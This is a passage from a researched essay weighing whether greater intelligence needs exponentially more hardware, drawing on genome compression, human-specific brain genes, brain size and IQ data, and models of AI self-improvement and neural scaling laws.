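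Rules of this kind need very few extra instructions to produce more hardware. Writing down a number N takes about log₂ N bits, so a rule that sets the number of neurons becomes one bit longer when that number doubles. If the exponential claim were true of neurons, and each step in ability required ten times as many, the rule would grow by only 3.3 bits per step. A brain ten times as large would also need changes to its blood supply, the skull and the timing of growth, so the genome would need more than 3.3 extra bits per step, but the increase needn't be proportional to the number of neurons.

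### The genomic bottleneck

Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory and one of Shuvaev's co-authors, uses the term "genomic bottleneck" for the mismatch between a small genome and a large brain. The mismatch is most puzzling for behaviour that animals perform without practice, such as spiders building webs soon after birth or newly hatched turtles heading for the sea. *Complex computation from developmental priors* argues that evolution builds crucial behaviours into the brain's initial wiring when the need to survive outweighs the value of learning.

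Shuvaev and colleagues tested whether a small set of numbers could specify a large artificial neural network that works before any training. They used a small "genomic" network to generate the connections of the large network, which performs the task.

1. They give every neuron in the large network a label made of binary digits.
2. The genomic network takes the labels of two neurons and outputs the strength of the connection between them. Running it on every pair produces the whole large network.
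3. They train the large network briefly on the task, which changes its connections.
4. They train the genomic network to reproduce the new connections. It is too small to memorise them, so it has to find regularities.
5. They generate the large network again from the genomic one and repeat the cycle, 500 times in the experiment on handwritten digits.

In that experiment, genomic networks containing 1,973 numbers in total generated a network containing 636,010. The table compares the accuracy of the generated networks, before any further training, with that of a fully trained network. Random guessing scores 10% on both tasks.

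| Task | Compression | Accuracy before training | Accuracy of a fully trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Colour pictures in ten categories | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

A network for the video game BeamRider still played very well from the start after about 3,500-fold compression.

Compression sometimes improved what the network learned. In a simulation of a running cheetah, ordinary training often produced a cheetah that moved forward by tumbling or sliding on its back. With compressed networks, it ran normally. When Shuvaev and colleagues then increased gravity by half, the compressed networks also adapted faster, because the tumbling cheetahs first had to unlearn tumbling. But compression didn't speed up learning in general. On the colour pictures, the generated networks started at a higher level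 and then improved at the usual rate. A network generated for digits learned to recognise clothing slightly more slowly than an untrained one.

According to Shuvaev and colleagues, the human cortex would need to be compressed by a factor of between 100,000 and a million, roughly 30 to 300 times more than they achieved in BeamRider. They argue that the minimum size of the genomic network grows only as the logarithm of the number of neurons, so larger networks should be easier to compress. This is plausible, but nobody has tested it on anything the size of a cortex. Their method also passes learned improvements back into the genome, which evolution can't do. The simulations are therefore good evidence that capable networks can have short descriptions, but much weaker evidence about how easily natural selection could find them.

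### How a few changes add many neurons

The neurons of the cortex descend from progenitor cells, which can divide to make either more progenitors or neurons. If every progenitor makes one more round of progenitors before switching to neurons, the cortex ends up with twice as many. A human cortex has about two and a half times as many neurons as a chimpanzee's, which corresponds to 1.3 extra rounds. Real progenitors don't all switch at the same moment, but the calculation shows why a small change in timing can have a large effect.

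Several genes found only in humans seem to act this way. The NOTCH2NL genes are incomplete copies of NOTCH2, a gene that cells use to communicate. *Genetic diversity and regulatory features of human-specific NOTCH2NL duplications* (Real, Hebbar and colleagues, 2026) dates the working human copies to between 2.2 and 3.7 million years ago. Other apes have similar copies, but these probably can't make a stable protein because they still have four base pairs that the human copies lost. The human protein makes progenitors renew themselves more often and delays their change into neurons, so more progenitors are available later. Each copy is about 70,000 base pairs long, and the three working ones together take up less than 0.01% of the genome.

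Experiments support this account. *Human-Specific Genes, Cortical Progenitor Cells, and Microcephaly* reports that raising the activity of NOTCH2NLB, one of the three genes, in human progenitors grown from stem cells made each progenitor produce more cells and more neurons. When researchers deleted NOTCH2NL from human brain organoids (small pieces of brain-like tissue grown from stem cells), the organoids were smaller than normal and their progenitors turned into neurons too early, according to *Transcriptional Regulators and Human-Specific/Primate-Specific Genes in Neocortical Neurogenesis*.

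Evidence from patients is harder to interpret. Some people lack a stretch of chromosome 1 that contains NOTCH2NL genes, and others have an extra copy of it. *Unraveling mechanisms of human brain evolution* reports abnormally small heads in 72% of people with the deletion and abnormally large heads in 42% of those with the duplication. But the stretch contains other genes, including NBPF14, which is also specific to humans. *A dyad of human-specific NBPF14 and NOTCH2NLB orchestrates cortical progenitor abundance* found that NBPF14 works with NOTCH2NLB.

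The genetic change that produced ARHGAP11B was even smaller. The gene arose about five million years ago as a partial copy of another gene, and its effect on progenitors depends on a later change to a single base pair. Fischer, Fernández Ortuño and colleagues (2022), in *Human-specific ARHGAP11B ensures human-like basal progenitor levels in hominid cerebral organoids*, added the gene to chimpanzee organoids. Within two days, this doubled the share of treated cells and their descendants that were basal progenitors, which are important for enlarging the cortex. When they blocked the gene's action in human organoids, the number of these progenitors fell to the chimpanzee level. The organoids were only a few millimetres across, and most results came from one cell line per species, so the exact match with chimpanzees may be partly luck.

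The gene has similar effects in living brains. Kalebic, Gilardi and colleagues (2018), in *Human-specific ARHGAP11B induces hallmarks of neocortical expansion in developing ferret neocortex*, found that ferrets with the gene had more progenitors and produced neurons for longer. Fischer and colleagues also cite a marmoset experiment in which the gene made the fetal cortex larger and more folded, and a mouse experiment in which adults had both a larger cortex and better cognitive abilities. The mouse experiment is the most relevant to the physical resources intelligence requires. As with the guppies bred for larger brains, a small inherited change added neurons and improved performance, although the gene could also have improved performance in some other way.

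These genes do not shape the human brain in a simple way. Real and colleagues examined 69 haplotypes, the sets of chromosomes inherited from one parent, and found that in a third of them a copy of NOTCH2NLA had replaced NOTCH2NLB. Another family of genes linked to the growth of the frontal cortex, TBC1D3, varies from 3 to 39 copies. According to *NPEPPS segmental duplication drives position effect expression of TBC1D3*, a single copy accounts for between 45% and 96% of the family's activity, so the other copies may matter little.

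### What the complete ape genomes changed

The often-quoted difference of about 1% between human and chimpanzee DNA includes only single-letter changes in the parts of the two genomes that are easy to line up. Older comparisons left out many of the most repetitive parts because researchers couldn't assemble them. Yoo and colleagues produced nearly complete genomes for six species of ape and found that between 12.5% and 27.3% of an ape genome failed to line up one-to-one with another's.

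The range covers comparisons among all the apes. Much of the mismatch comes from sequences that evolve quickly or are arranged differently in one species, and some comes from the difficulty of aligning repeats. The mismatch therefore doesn't mean that up to a quarter of the human genome consists of new instructions. The two genomes are still almost equal in length.

The human lineage hasn't gained an unusual amount of DNA either. Humans have about 42 million base pairs of long duplications that no other ape shares, while gorillas have about 70 million of their own and orangutans about 100 million, so having more duplicated DNA doesn't by itself make a species more intelligent. Each of the other apes has gained, duplicated or lost slightly more than a thousand genes compared with humans. Yoo and colleagues searched 19,244 primate genes for ones largely restricted to humans and found six candidates.

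The new genomes do affect a dispute about what makes ape species different. The usual view is that small changes in regulatory DNA, which controls the activity of genes, matter most. Yoo and colleagues think their results challenge this view. They point to duplications that have created hundreds of potential new genes in each lineage, and to four human gene families, including NOTCH2NL, that researchers have linked to the growth of the frontal cortex. But nobody knows what most of the potential genes do. They also found 3,268 regions that changed unusually fast in the human lineage, more than twice the earlier count, and these regions often lie in regulatory DNA. It seems too early to say which kind of change mattered more.

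Under either answer, the total genetic information needed for intelligence is small. On average, an ape lineage differs in structure from the others across 327 million base pairs. Even if all such regions in humans carried instructions for the brain, they could hold at most 82 megabytes. That limit leaves out single-letter changes elsewhere, but it is certainly far too high, because these regions include large amounts of satellite DNA.

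### Larger genomes and simpler brains

A longer genome can even make a brain simpler. More DNA needs a larger nucleus, and cells with larger nuclei tend to divide more slowly and to be larger, so a brain of a given size has room for fewer neurons. If cell volume grew in proportion to DNA, an axolotl's neurons would be ten times as large as ours, and a tenth as many would fit in the same space.

In the 1990s the neurobiologist Gerhard Roth and colleagues linked large genomes and large cells to simpler brains in salamanders. The hellbender study also lists reduced neural complexity and changes to the skeleton and circulation among the traits that go with long genomes in these animals. The link is a correlation, though, and genome size may not be the only cause. Many salamanders keep juvenile features as adults, and *Study of Natural Longlife Juvenility and Tissue Regeneration in Caudate Amphibians*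 describes theories that attribute their simplified organs to this as well as to genome size. The two explanations may overlap, since slow cell division could also leave an animal's development unfinished.

Birds have the opposite combination of short genomes, small cells and densely packed neurons. Flight may have favoured both the short genomes and the compact brains, because small cells exchange oxygen quickly. But a short genome isn't enough to make a bird clever. A chicken's genome is about as short as a crow's, so the difference between their brains must come from what the DNA specifies.

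Genome size also seems to affect cells too weakly to matter among apes, because a gorilla's genome is only about 15% longer than ours. It matters in salamanders because their genomes are many times as long as ours. Salamanders are strong evidence against the idea that more DNA brings more intelligence, since their extra DNA may take up space that neurons could have used.

### What a short genome does not show

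The genome's 775 megabytes don't fully describe an adult mind, because people learn much of what they can do from information in the world. A short genome also doesn't mean that the finished brain uses little energy. The instructions for adding a billion neurons may take a few bits, but the neurons still need about 6 kilocalories a day.

A short genome also does not show that its instructions were easy to find. Shuvaev and colleagues describe evolution as a relatively slow and inefficient method that succeeds by working on enormous numbers of individuals in parallel over hundreds of millions of years. Describing a change to the genome is much easier than discovering which change to make. A mutation at any of 3.1 billion positions can substitute one of three other letters, which gives 9.3 billion possible single-letter changes. Specifying one of them takes 33 bits. Specifying ten takes about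 330 bits, less than a line of text, but there are more than 10⁹⁰ ways to choose ten.

Evolution can keep each useful change and build on it, so it doesn't have to test every combination. This works best when every step helps the animal on its own, but some steps don't. The partial gene copy that became ARHGAP11B existed before the single-letter change that let it increase the number of progenitor cells, so it must have survived until then by chance or for some other reason.

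## Comparing humans with chimpanzees and with one another

A few genetic changes helped give humans brains about three times as large as a chimpanzee's. Mental ability rose a great deal as the brain grew, and fossils show roughly how much it grew. Living people also differ in brain size and test scores, though over a much smaller range.

### From chimpanzee to human

The table compares chimpanzees and modern humans with two extinct relatives. Australopithecines walked upright in Africa roughly four to two million years ago. Neanderthals lived in Europe and western Asia until about 40,000 years ago.

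| Species | Brain volume (cm³) | Neurons in the brain | Neurons in the cortex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | 320–480 | 28 billion (predicted) | 7.4 billion |
| Australopithecines | 375–550 | 27–35 billion (predicted) | 7–9 billion (estimated) |
| Neanderthal | 1,172–1,740 | 76–90 billion (predicted) | 14–17 billion (estimated) |
| Modern human | 1,250–1,400 | 86 billion | 16 billion |

Most of the volumes come from Cornélio, de Bittencourt-Navarrete and colleagues (2016), in *Human Brain Expansion during Evolution Is Independent of Fire Control and Cooking*. The Neanderthal range comes from *Endocranial volumes and human evolution*, which gives an average of 1,415 cm³ for 25 adults. Herculano-Houzel and Kaas (2011), in *Gorilla and Orangutan Brains Conform to the Primate Cellular Scaling Rules*, predicted the neuron totals from brain size, so the totals for extinct species contain no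 information beyond the volumes. The cortical estimates assume that the cortex held the same share of neurons in australopithecines as in chimpanzees (26%), and the same share in Neanderthals as in modern humans (19%).

The chimpanzee's cortex is the best measured non-human cortex. Collins, Turner and colleagues (2016), in *Cortical cell and neuron density estimates in one chimpanzee hemisphere*, sampled 742 places across one half of a chimpanzee's cortex and estimated that this half held 3.7 billion neurons. Doubling that gives 7.4 billion for the whole cortex, close to the 8 billion that Herculano-Houzel and colleagues cite from an earlier prediction. A fifth of the neurons were in the primary visual cortex, which does the early processing of what the eyes see, so even the cortical count includes many neurons that have little to do with reasoning.

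A human brain has about 3.1 times as many neurons as a chimpanzee's, and a human cortex about 2.2 times as many. The cortical ratio is uncertain because *The uniqueness of the human brain* lists three studies of human cortices with averages of 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion neurons, which would put the ratio between 1.4 and 2.8.

The threefold difference in neuron count between humans and chimpanzees is small compared with the range needed to tell whether the neurons required grow exponentially, quadratically or linearly with ability. If each additional unit of ability takes ten times as many neurons, a human is half a unit above a chimpanzee. If neurons grow as the square of ability, a human is 1.8 times as able as a chimpanzee, and if they grow linearly, 3.1 times.

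### Great gains without a hundredfold larger brain

Yudkowsky uses this history against anyone who holds that greater intelligence always requires exponentially more hardware. His argument runs as follows.

1. Modern humans solve problems far better than australopithecines did.
2. A human brain is only about four times as large as a chimpanzee's, and australopithecine brains were about the size of a chimpanzee's.
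3. Evolution also had about five million years to improve the brain's design.
4. If further ability took exponentially more hardware even while the design improved, such a large gain should have required a far larger brain, perhaps a hundred times as large.
5. It didn't, so large gains don't always need exponentially more hardware.

Yudkowsky's fourfold figure is a little high, since the middle of the human range is 3.3 times the middle of the chimpanzee range, but a lower figure strengthens his argument. The argument is weak at the fourth step, because exponential growth can be slow. A fourfold increase fits an exponential curve if b, the factor per unit of ability, is small enough. If the gain from australopithecine to human was one unit, b is 4; if it was two units, b is 2; and if it was ten, b is about 1.15. Nobody has measured the gain on an interval scale, so the fossils can't rule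 out any of these values, though they do rule out a curve on which a gain of that size always requires a hundredfold increase.

This result is still useful because the pessimistic conclusion depends on a large factor. Suppose a human is one step above a chimpanzee, and each further step of the same size also takes three times as many neurons. Ten more steps would take 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, times as many neurons as a human brain has. At 25 watts per 86 billion neurons, they would use about 1.5 megawatts, less than one large wind turbine can produce. Lack of power wouldn't rule out even a mind that far above ours. The calculation assumes that the design keeps improving as it did during human evolution, because the factor of three already reflects those improvements.

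The human lineage is much less informative about the effect of brain size when the design stays fixed, as Yudkowsky concedes. He thinks most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees lies in the brain's algorithms, so the comparison can't show what a chimpanzee's brain would gain from tripling in size with its organisation unchanged.

### Why brains grew while their design improved

Yudkowsky draws a further conclusion from the fact that brains grew at all. He reasons that natural selection balances an animal's energy budget. If spending a little more energy on the immune system would produce more surviving offspring than spending it on the brain, selection shifts energy to the immune system until the two returns are about equal.

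Suppose a mutation lets the human brain do the same work with 19% of the body's energy instead of 20%. If more thinking would bring little benefit, the brain should shrink and the animal should use the saved energy elsewhere. Similarly, people whose rooms are already bright enough pay less for lighting when they buy more efficient bulbs. Yet the brains of hominins (humans and their extinct relatives since the split from chimpanzees) grew. Yudkowsky concludes that better algorithms increased the benefit of each addition to the brain. He compares this with the Jevons paradox in economics, in which cheaper or more efficient lighting leads people to buy so much more of it that they spend more on lighting in total.

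A simple model shows how this bears on the cost curves. Let each unit of ability earn an animal v extra offspring, and let each unit of brain tissue cost it p offspring because of the food it needs. Selection favours the brain size R* at which the last piece of tissue earns just what it costs. On the exponential curve this is

R* = v / (p · ln b)

and on the quadratic curve, R = c · I², it is

R* = v² / (4 · c · p²)

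The exponential formula for the best brain size doesn't include R₀, so a better design that cuts the hardware needed for every level of ability to a third leaves that size unchanged. On the quadratic curve, the same improvement cuts c to a third and makes the best brain three times as large. If hardware needs grow quadratically, we would therefore expect brains to grow as their design improves. If hardware needs grow exponentially, the best brain size triples only if b falls (from 10 to about 2.2, for example), ability becomes more valuable, or food becomes easier to get.

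All of those may have happened. An animal that can talk and make tools probably gains more from each unit of ability than one that can't, which raises v. Food is the best-studied possibility. Judaš, Sedmak and Kostović (2013), in *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity*, report that the brain uses about 87% of a newborn's resting energy and 44% of a five-year-old's. They think that the energy a mother can supply limits how large her offspring's brains can grow, and that better food and help from other adults relaxed this limit. In the model, this lowers p, and the brain grows without any change in its design.

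Cooking may have contributed less to the growth of the human brain than Fonseca-Azevedo and Herculano-Houzel argued in *Metabolic constraint imposes tradeoff between body size and number of brain neurons*. Cornélio and colleagues reply that brains began to grow long before people controlled fire, for which the earliest strong evidence is 790,000 years old. In *Quantum Leaps in Human Biocultural Evolution and the Relationship to Cranial Capacity*, a study of 193 fossils, cranial volumes stay near or below 500 cm³ until about two million years ago and then rise in the genus *Homo*. Cornélio and colleagues fit a straight line to the whole period, which seems wrong given those fossils, but either way most of the growth from 500 to 1,000 cm³ came before any clear evidence of controlled fire.

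They also calculate that a 110-kilogram gorilla with 33 billion neurons needs about 3,700 kilocalories a day, and that a gorilla ten kilograms lighter could support 60 billion on the same food. In their model, neurons need little energy compared with muscle, but the model doesn't explain why apes never evolved smaller bodies and more neurons. Perhaps a smaller body would reduce a gorilla's number of offspring by more than the extra neurons would increase it.

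In *New report*, a summary of his report, Yudkowsky says that the growth of hominin brains is evidence of rising returns in offspring, not a direct measure of how intelligence scales with brain size. The gain in offspring depends on how much ability a larger brain adds and how many more offspring that ability produces, and the fossils show only the product of the two. Larger brains also make each improvement in design more valuable, since it runs on more hardware, so progress in size and progress in design are hard to separate even in principle.

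### More neurons or better wiring

Yudkowsky's belief that the design improved conflicts with a well-known view of the human brain. In *The Human Brain in Numbers*, Herculano-Houzel (2009) calculated that a typical primate brain of 1.5 kg should have 93 billion neurons, close to the human figure of 86 billion. In a chapter of *In the Light of Evolution* (2013), she calls the human brain a scaled-up primate brain and suggests that people owe their abilities mainly to its very large number of neurons. *No relative expansion of the number of prefrontal neurons* (2016) supports her view. It reports that the prefrontal region, which is important for planning, holds about 8% of cortical neurons in humans and other primates alike. At that share of the cortical counts above, a human would have about 1.3 billion prefrontal neurons and a chimpanzee about 0.6 billion.

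If Herculano-Houzel is right, humans and chimpanzees have brains of nearly the same design, and the whole difference in ability came from a threefold increase in hardware. That would be a remarkably large gain for a threefold increase. She suggests that ability may rise exponentially with the number of neurons, because neurons work in combination, and that it may jump at certain thresholds. The exponential claim is the reverse, that the number of neurons needed rises exponentially with ability. Her suggestion is only a conjecture, because although the number of possible combinations grows exponentially, nobody has shown that the number of useful ones does.

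Her figures could help test it. A human has about three times as many neurons as a gorilla, and a gorilla about three times as many as a baboon. If ability requires exponentially more neurons, the two gaps in ability should be equal. If ability rises faster than that, the gap between human and gorilla should be larger. Most people would say it is much larger, but they would be relying on intuition and comparing educated adults with apes. The cylinder task can't test this because gorillas already score 94% on it.

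There are good reasons to doubt that the number of neurons alone explains the gap. A scaling rule describes how many neurons a brain has but not how they connect. The fit is also imperfect. The same rules predict 25 billion neurons for the cortex of a 1.5 kg brain, but the human cortex has 16 billion. Herculano-Houzel calls this slightly below expectations, though the shortfall is more than a third. She also accepts that the brain's arrangement contributes, for instance through the amount of white matter behind the forehead.

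The variation among people is harder to reconcile with her view. According to *The uniqueness of the human brain*, human cortices in one study held between 10 and 25 billion neurons, a range wider than the average difference between humans and chimpanzees. In another study, the lowest human count was 7.2 billion, slightly below the chimpanzee's 7.4 billion. Counting errors must account for part of this variation. But if even half of it is real, some people have far fewer cortical neurons than others without their intelligence being anywhere near halfway between a typical person's and a chimpanzee's.

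Yudkowsky credits the design because organs can change size quickly. He argues that if quadrupling an australopithecine's brain had been enough to make a human, humans would have evolved much sooner. The guppies bred for brain size support the premise. Their large-brained and small-brained lines differed by 15% in brain size after five generations, and a lineage that kept changing at half that rate would triple its brain size in fewer than 100 generations. Hominins took about two million years. But unlike the captive guppies, hominins had to find the extra food themselves, so the delay could reflect the difficulty of finding food as easily as the time needed to evolve a better design.

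Small-brained human relatives may be better evidence that brain design affects intelligence. *Homo floresiensis*, which lived on the Indonesian island of Flores until about 50,000 years ago, had a brain of about 430 cm³, as small as a chimpanzee's. According to *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex*, it nevertheless made sophisticated tools. If so, a better-designed brain can be more capable than a chimpanzee's without being larger. However, as with bees, one skill is a poor guide to general ability, and researchers cannot test the other abilities of an extinct species.

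### How much of the gap is culture

People have landed on the Moon and chimpanzees haven't, but no human brain achieved that alone. Yudkowsky sets out this objection at length. There are far more people than chimpanzees, and language lets people build on what others have learned. Whatever part of our success comes from numbers and shared knowledge can't also be credited to better brains. If learning from one another was a threshold our ancestors crossed once, a further increase in brain size may never bring a comparable gain.

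To show how sharp such a threshold could be, he suggests that a thousand individuals who pass on just 1% of what they learn might outdo a hundred million who pass on nothing. Raising the share from 1% to 99% might then bring a much smaller gain. But he also points out that printing brought large gains long after speech and writing, and he doubts that chimpanzees would ever understand linear algebra, even if they could copy skills directly from one to another. He thinks humans have probably crossed real thresholds, but it would be odd if a species as young as ours had already crossed all of them.

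An experiment helps separate individual ability from shared knowledge. Herrmann and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, gave the same tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half, who could talk a little but had no schooling. Some tests were about the physical world, such as tracking a hidden reward, judging which of two amounts was larger or choosing a suitable tool. Others were social, such as copying a demonstrated solution or working out what another individual was looking at or trying to do.

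| Tests | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Social | 74% | about a third | about a third |

Herrmann and colleagues conclude that children start with special skills for learning from others, rather than with more intelligence of every kind. These skills later give them access to all of their culture's knowledge.

At two and a half, a child's brain has reached about four-fifths of its adult volume, some 2.6 times the volume of a chimpanzee's. At the cylinder task's rate of 5.5 points per doubling, the children should have led the chimpanzees by about eight points in the physical scores, but they had no lead. An adult would do far better, although almost all of an adult's cortical neurons are already present at birth. Most of the difference between a toddler and an adult must therefore come from growing connections and from learning, which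 a neuron count doesn't measure.

The chimpanzees were between 3 and 21 years old, so many had minds closer to maturity than the children's, which may have helped them. The experimenters were human, which probably helped the children most on the social tests. Equal scores at that age don't show that an adult chimpanzee could match an adult person who had grown up without a culture. But they do suggest that the obvious gap between the species overstates what three times as many neurons can do without culture. This weakens the first step of Yudkowsky's argument, and it weakens the scaled-up view even more, since on that view the extra neurons should account for the whole gap.

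### Brain volume and IQ among people

People share a language, a species and, broadly, a brain design, so comparing them with one another avoids some of these difficulties. Yudkowsky puts the correlation between brain size and IQ at around 0.3, and later estimates are slightly lower. *Meta-analysis of associations between human brain volume and intelligence differences* (Pietschnig, Penke and colleagues, 2015) combined 88 studies of more than 8,000 people and found a correlation of 0.24. Pietschnig and a partly different team repeated the analysis in 2022 with more than 26,000 people. Most reasonable ways of analysing the data gave correlations in the mid-0.20s, with extremes of 0.10 and 0.37.

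A correlation of 0.24 means that brain volume accounts for about 6% of the variation in IQ. Of two people picked at random, the one with the larger brain would have the higher IQ about 58% of the time.

Some of the correlation could come from conditions that affect both measures, such as poor nutrition or parasites in childhood. Comparing siblings removes many of these, because siblings usually grow up in the same home. Herculano-Houzel cites a 2000 study by Schoenemann and colleagues that found no significant correlation within families. But the study had only 36 pairs of sisters, and in a sample that small, chance alone shifts a correlation by about 0.17. *The causal influence of brain size on human intelligence* (Lee, McGue and colleagues, 2019) reports a within-family correlation of 0.18 among 1,022 people, after correcting for measurement error. So a larger brain probably raises scores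 slightly, though part of the ordinary correlation may have other causes.

The slope follows from the correlation. The standard deviation of brain volume is about 10% of the average, or some 130 cm³, and the standard deviation of IQ is 15 points. A person whose brain is one standard deviation larger than average should therefore score

0.24 × 15 = 3.6 points

above average. The table extends this to a doubled brain in two ways. If every 10% increase adds the same number of points, as on the exponential curve, a doubling is worth 7.3 standard deviations. If every 130 cm³ adds the same number, as on the linear curve, it is worth ten.

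| Correlation | Points for 10% more volume | Points for a doubled brain, exponential curve | Points for a doubled brain, linear curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.18 (within families) | 2.7 | 20 | 27 |
| 0.24 (2015 average) | 3.6 | 26 | 36 |
| 0.37 (highest in 2022) | 5.6 | 40 | 56 |

On the exponential curve with the middle correlation, ten times the volume would add 87 points, which is within the LessWrong post's range of 25 to 100 points for each tenfold increase in resources. This agreement means very little, because none of these extrapolations is sound.

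One reason is that the data can't distinguish between the curves. For a brain 20% larger than average, which is already unusual, the exponential curve predicts a gain of 6.9 IQ points and the linear one 7.2. No IQ test could detect that 0.3-point difference. The predictions are ten points apart for a brain twice the average size, but nobody has a brain that large, so no measurement supports either one.

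Brain volume is also a poor proxy for the number of neurons within one species. In preliminary work on rats of the same age, Herculano-Houzel found that larger brains didn't have more neurons, and she warns against assuming that a rule for differences between species also holds between individuals. The slope may therefore reflect thicker insulation, more connections or better general health, and doubling the number of neurons might have a larger or smaller effect than the slope suggests.

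The slope measured among people fails badly when extended to chimpanzees, whose brains are about 70% smaller than a person's. With the middle correlation, a person with a brain that small would have an IQ of about 75 on the linear curve and about 55 on the exponential curve. Most people with an IQ of 75 hold conversations and many can read, whereas no chimpanzee has learned a human language. Something besides brain volume separates the two species, and the slope doesn't include it.

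John von Neumann is the opposite case, since he had extraordinary ability and a head of ordinary size. Yudkowsky says that von Neumann doesn't seem to have needed a brain even twice the average size, though he produced far more than twice as much science as the average scientist. Yudkowsky thinks it more likely that other differences between people can greatly raise scientific output with almost no extra hardware than that a little extra brain brings enormous returns. Von Neumann's output also doesn't mean that he was many times as intelligent as his colleagues.

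Yudkowsky adds that a brain 25% larger than average can't by itself produce superhuman intelligence, because people with such brains already exist. If brain volumes follow a bell curve, about one person in 160, or some 50 million people alive today, has a brain that large. The slope predicts that they score nine points above average.

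## Testing the claim on artificial neural networks

People were arguing about the resources a machine would need to become more intelligent well before anyone could measure them. In 2014, Naam drew on computational chemistry to work out what might happen if an AI kept designing its own successors. A dollar buys trillions of times more computing power than it did in the 1950s, yet chemists still can't exactly simulate a system with more than a few electrons, and even their fastest approximate methods take four times as long when the problem doubles in size. Naam argued that if designing a mind is that hard, a self-improving AI will soon stop improving.

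Suppose that a team of researchers with a combined intelligence of 1 can build an AI with an intelligence of 2. Suppose also that a designer's output is proportional to its intelligence, and that the work of building a mind grows as the k-th power of that mind's intelligence. An AI of intelligence I can then build a successor with an intelligence of

I_next = 2 · I^(1/k)

When k is 2, the first AI builds one with an intelligence of 2.83, about 40% more than its own, and that AI builds one with 3.36, a gain of 19%. Naam gives these percentages. The series never passes 4, so the first AI's descendants can at most double its intelligence. The table also includes other values of k and a case in which each extra unit of intelligence takes ten times the work.

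| How the work grows | First AI | Second | Third | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to intelligence (k = 1) | 2 | 4 | 8 | None |
| Slightly faster (k = 1.1) | 2 | 3.8 | 6.7 | 2,048 |
| As the square (k = 2) | 2 | 2.8 | 3.4 | 4 |
| As the cube (k = 3) | 2 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 2.8 |
| Tenfold per unit | 2 | 2.3 | 2.4 | 2.4 |

Naam concludes that intelligence doesn't take off unless the difficulty grows linearly or very nearly so. The meaning of "very nearly" matters a lot, because when k is 1.1, progress also levels off, but at about a thousand times the first AI's intelligence.

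He also points to companies such as Intel, which has tens of thousands of people and probably millions of processor cores working on better processors. Those processors help to design the next ones, but this loop has never produced runaway growth. By Naam's account, the doubling time for processors stayed roughly constant, which is exponential growth, whereas the model with k = 2 predicts that growth should nearly stop after a few rounds. A likely reason for the difference is that Intel's resources weren't fixed, since it could hire more engineers and buy more computers.

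### Gwern's reply

In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, Gwern criticizes an earlier version of the model, in which an AI twice as intelligent as its makers could design one only 70% as intelligent as itself. (The square root of 2 is 1.41, which is 70% of 2.) Gwern objects that an AI can always copy itself, so its successor needn't be less intelligent. This objection doesn't apply to Naam's corrected figures, but the rest of Gwern's reply does.

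Programs have found the shortest route through 85,900 cities, and a route through 1.9 million that is within 0.05% of the shortest possible. Eliminating the last fraction of a per cent takes an enormous amount of computation, and few people need that precision. Computer scientists often rate a problem by how long an exact solution takes in the worst case, and by that standard this one quickly becomes infeasible as the number of cities grows. Similarly, the program AlphaFold 2 has learned to predict many protein structures accurately without simulating the physics exactly, although Naam had earlier used protein folding as an example of a problem that is hard for computers.

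The model also holds resources constant from one AI to the next, although some AIs could obtain more computers. Small gains can also be valuable. For example, a shipping company that cuts 1% or 2% of the waste from its routes can benefit substantially if its profit is only a few per cent of revenue.

Gwern illustrates this with a parable about two roundworms, each with 302 neurons, who debate whether a much cleverer worm is possible. The sceptic points out that a worm with a thousand neurons would need over three times as much food and would solve mazes only slightly better. The parable is a fair warning against judging larger minds by the problems that smaller ones care about, but it can't show how much a larger mind would gain.

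The writer William Hertling took a position between the two. He agreed with Naam that an AI wouldn't leap ahead within days, because testing takes time. If it had 1,000 ideas for improving itself and each took 12 hours to train and check, one round would take 1.4 years. But if computing power doubled every 18 months, an AI that first needed 10,000 computers would need about 100 after ten years and only one after twenty, so the original 10,000 could then run a population of such AIs.

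### The assumption that decides the dispute

With fixed resources, the outcome of Naam's model depends on whether k is above 1. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* gives a similar condition that researchers can check against history. If the quality of algorithms has grown faster than the research effort that produced it, the returns to research may be strong enough for automated research to become self-sustaining. Epoch adds that if the number of workers suddenly grows, how well research can be divided among them may matter more. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* also allows for self-improvement that only multiplies the speed of progress, or whose gains quickly fade.

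Evidence from 2026 is mixed. Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimates that the feedback from AI research would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He cites OpenAI's records of its own research, in which models working without help completed only 86% of the tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas also find that each unit of AI progress has cost more than the last, according to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*.

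METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, studied how AI affects research at the developer Anthropic, with less reassuring results. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary on the report, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR saw no strong diminishing returns, although Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR attributes perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI's part in the research, as Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) also reports. This is good evidence that the feedback exists, but it doesn't show that the feedback sustains itself, because even in Naam's model with k = 2 the first rounds bring sizeable gains.

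All of this concerns the effort needed to find a better design. Measuring how much hardware a given design needs requires changing only its size. Human evolution changed the brain's size and design together, as Yudkowsky concedes, but engineers can enlarge an artificial network without changing its design.

### How error falls with computation

An artificial neural network consists of simple units, loosely modelled on neurons, and the connections between them. Each connection has an adjustable strength, or parameter. Engineers train a language model by making it predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large amount of text and adjusting its parameters to reduce its errors. The average error is the loss. A scaling law relates the loss to the computation C used in training:

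L = L₀ + a · C^(−α)

L₀ is the part of the error that no model could remove, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The rest is the reducible error. The OpenAI curves of 2020 that Forethought analysed have an exponent α of 0.05 for computation and make no allowance for L₀. To halve the reducible error, C has to grow by a factor of

2^(1/0.05) = 2^20 = 1,048,576

or about a million.

| Computation | Reducible error that remains |
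|---|---|
| 1 | 100% |
| 10 times | 89% |
| 1,000 times | 71% |
| 1 million times | 50% |
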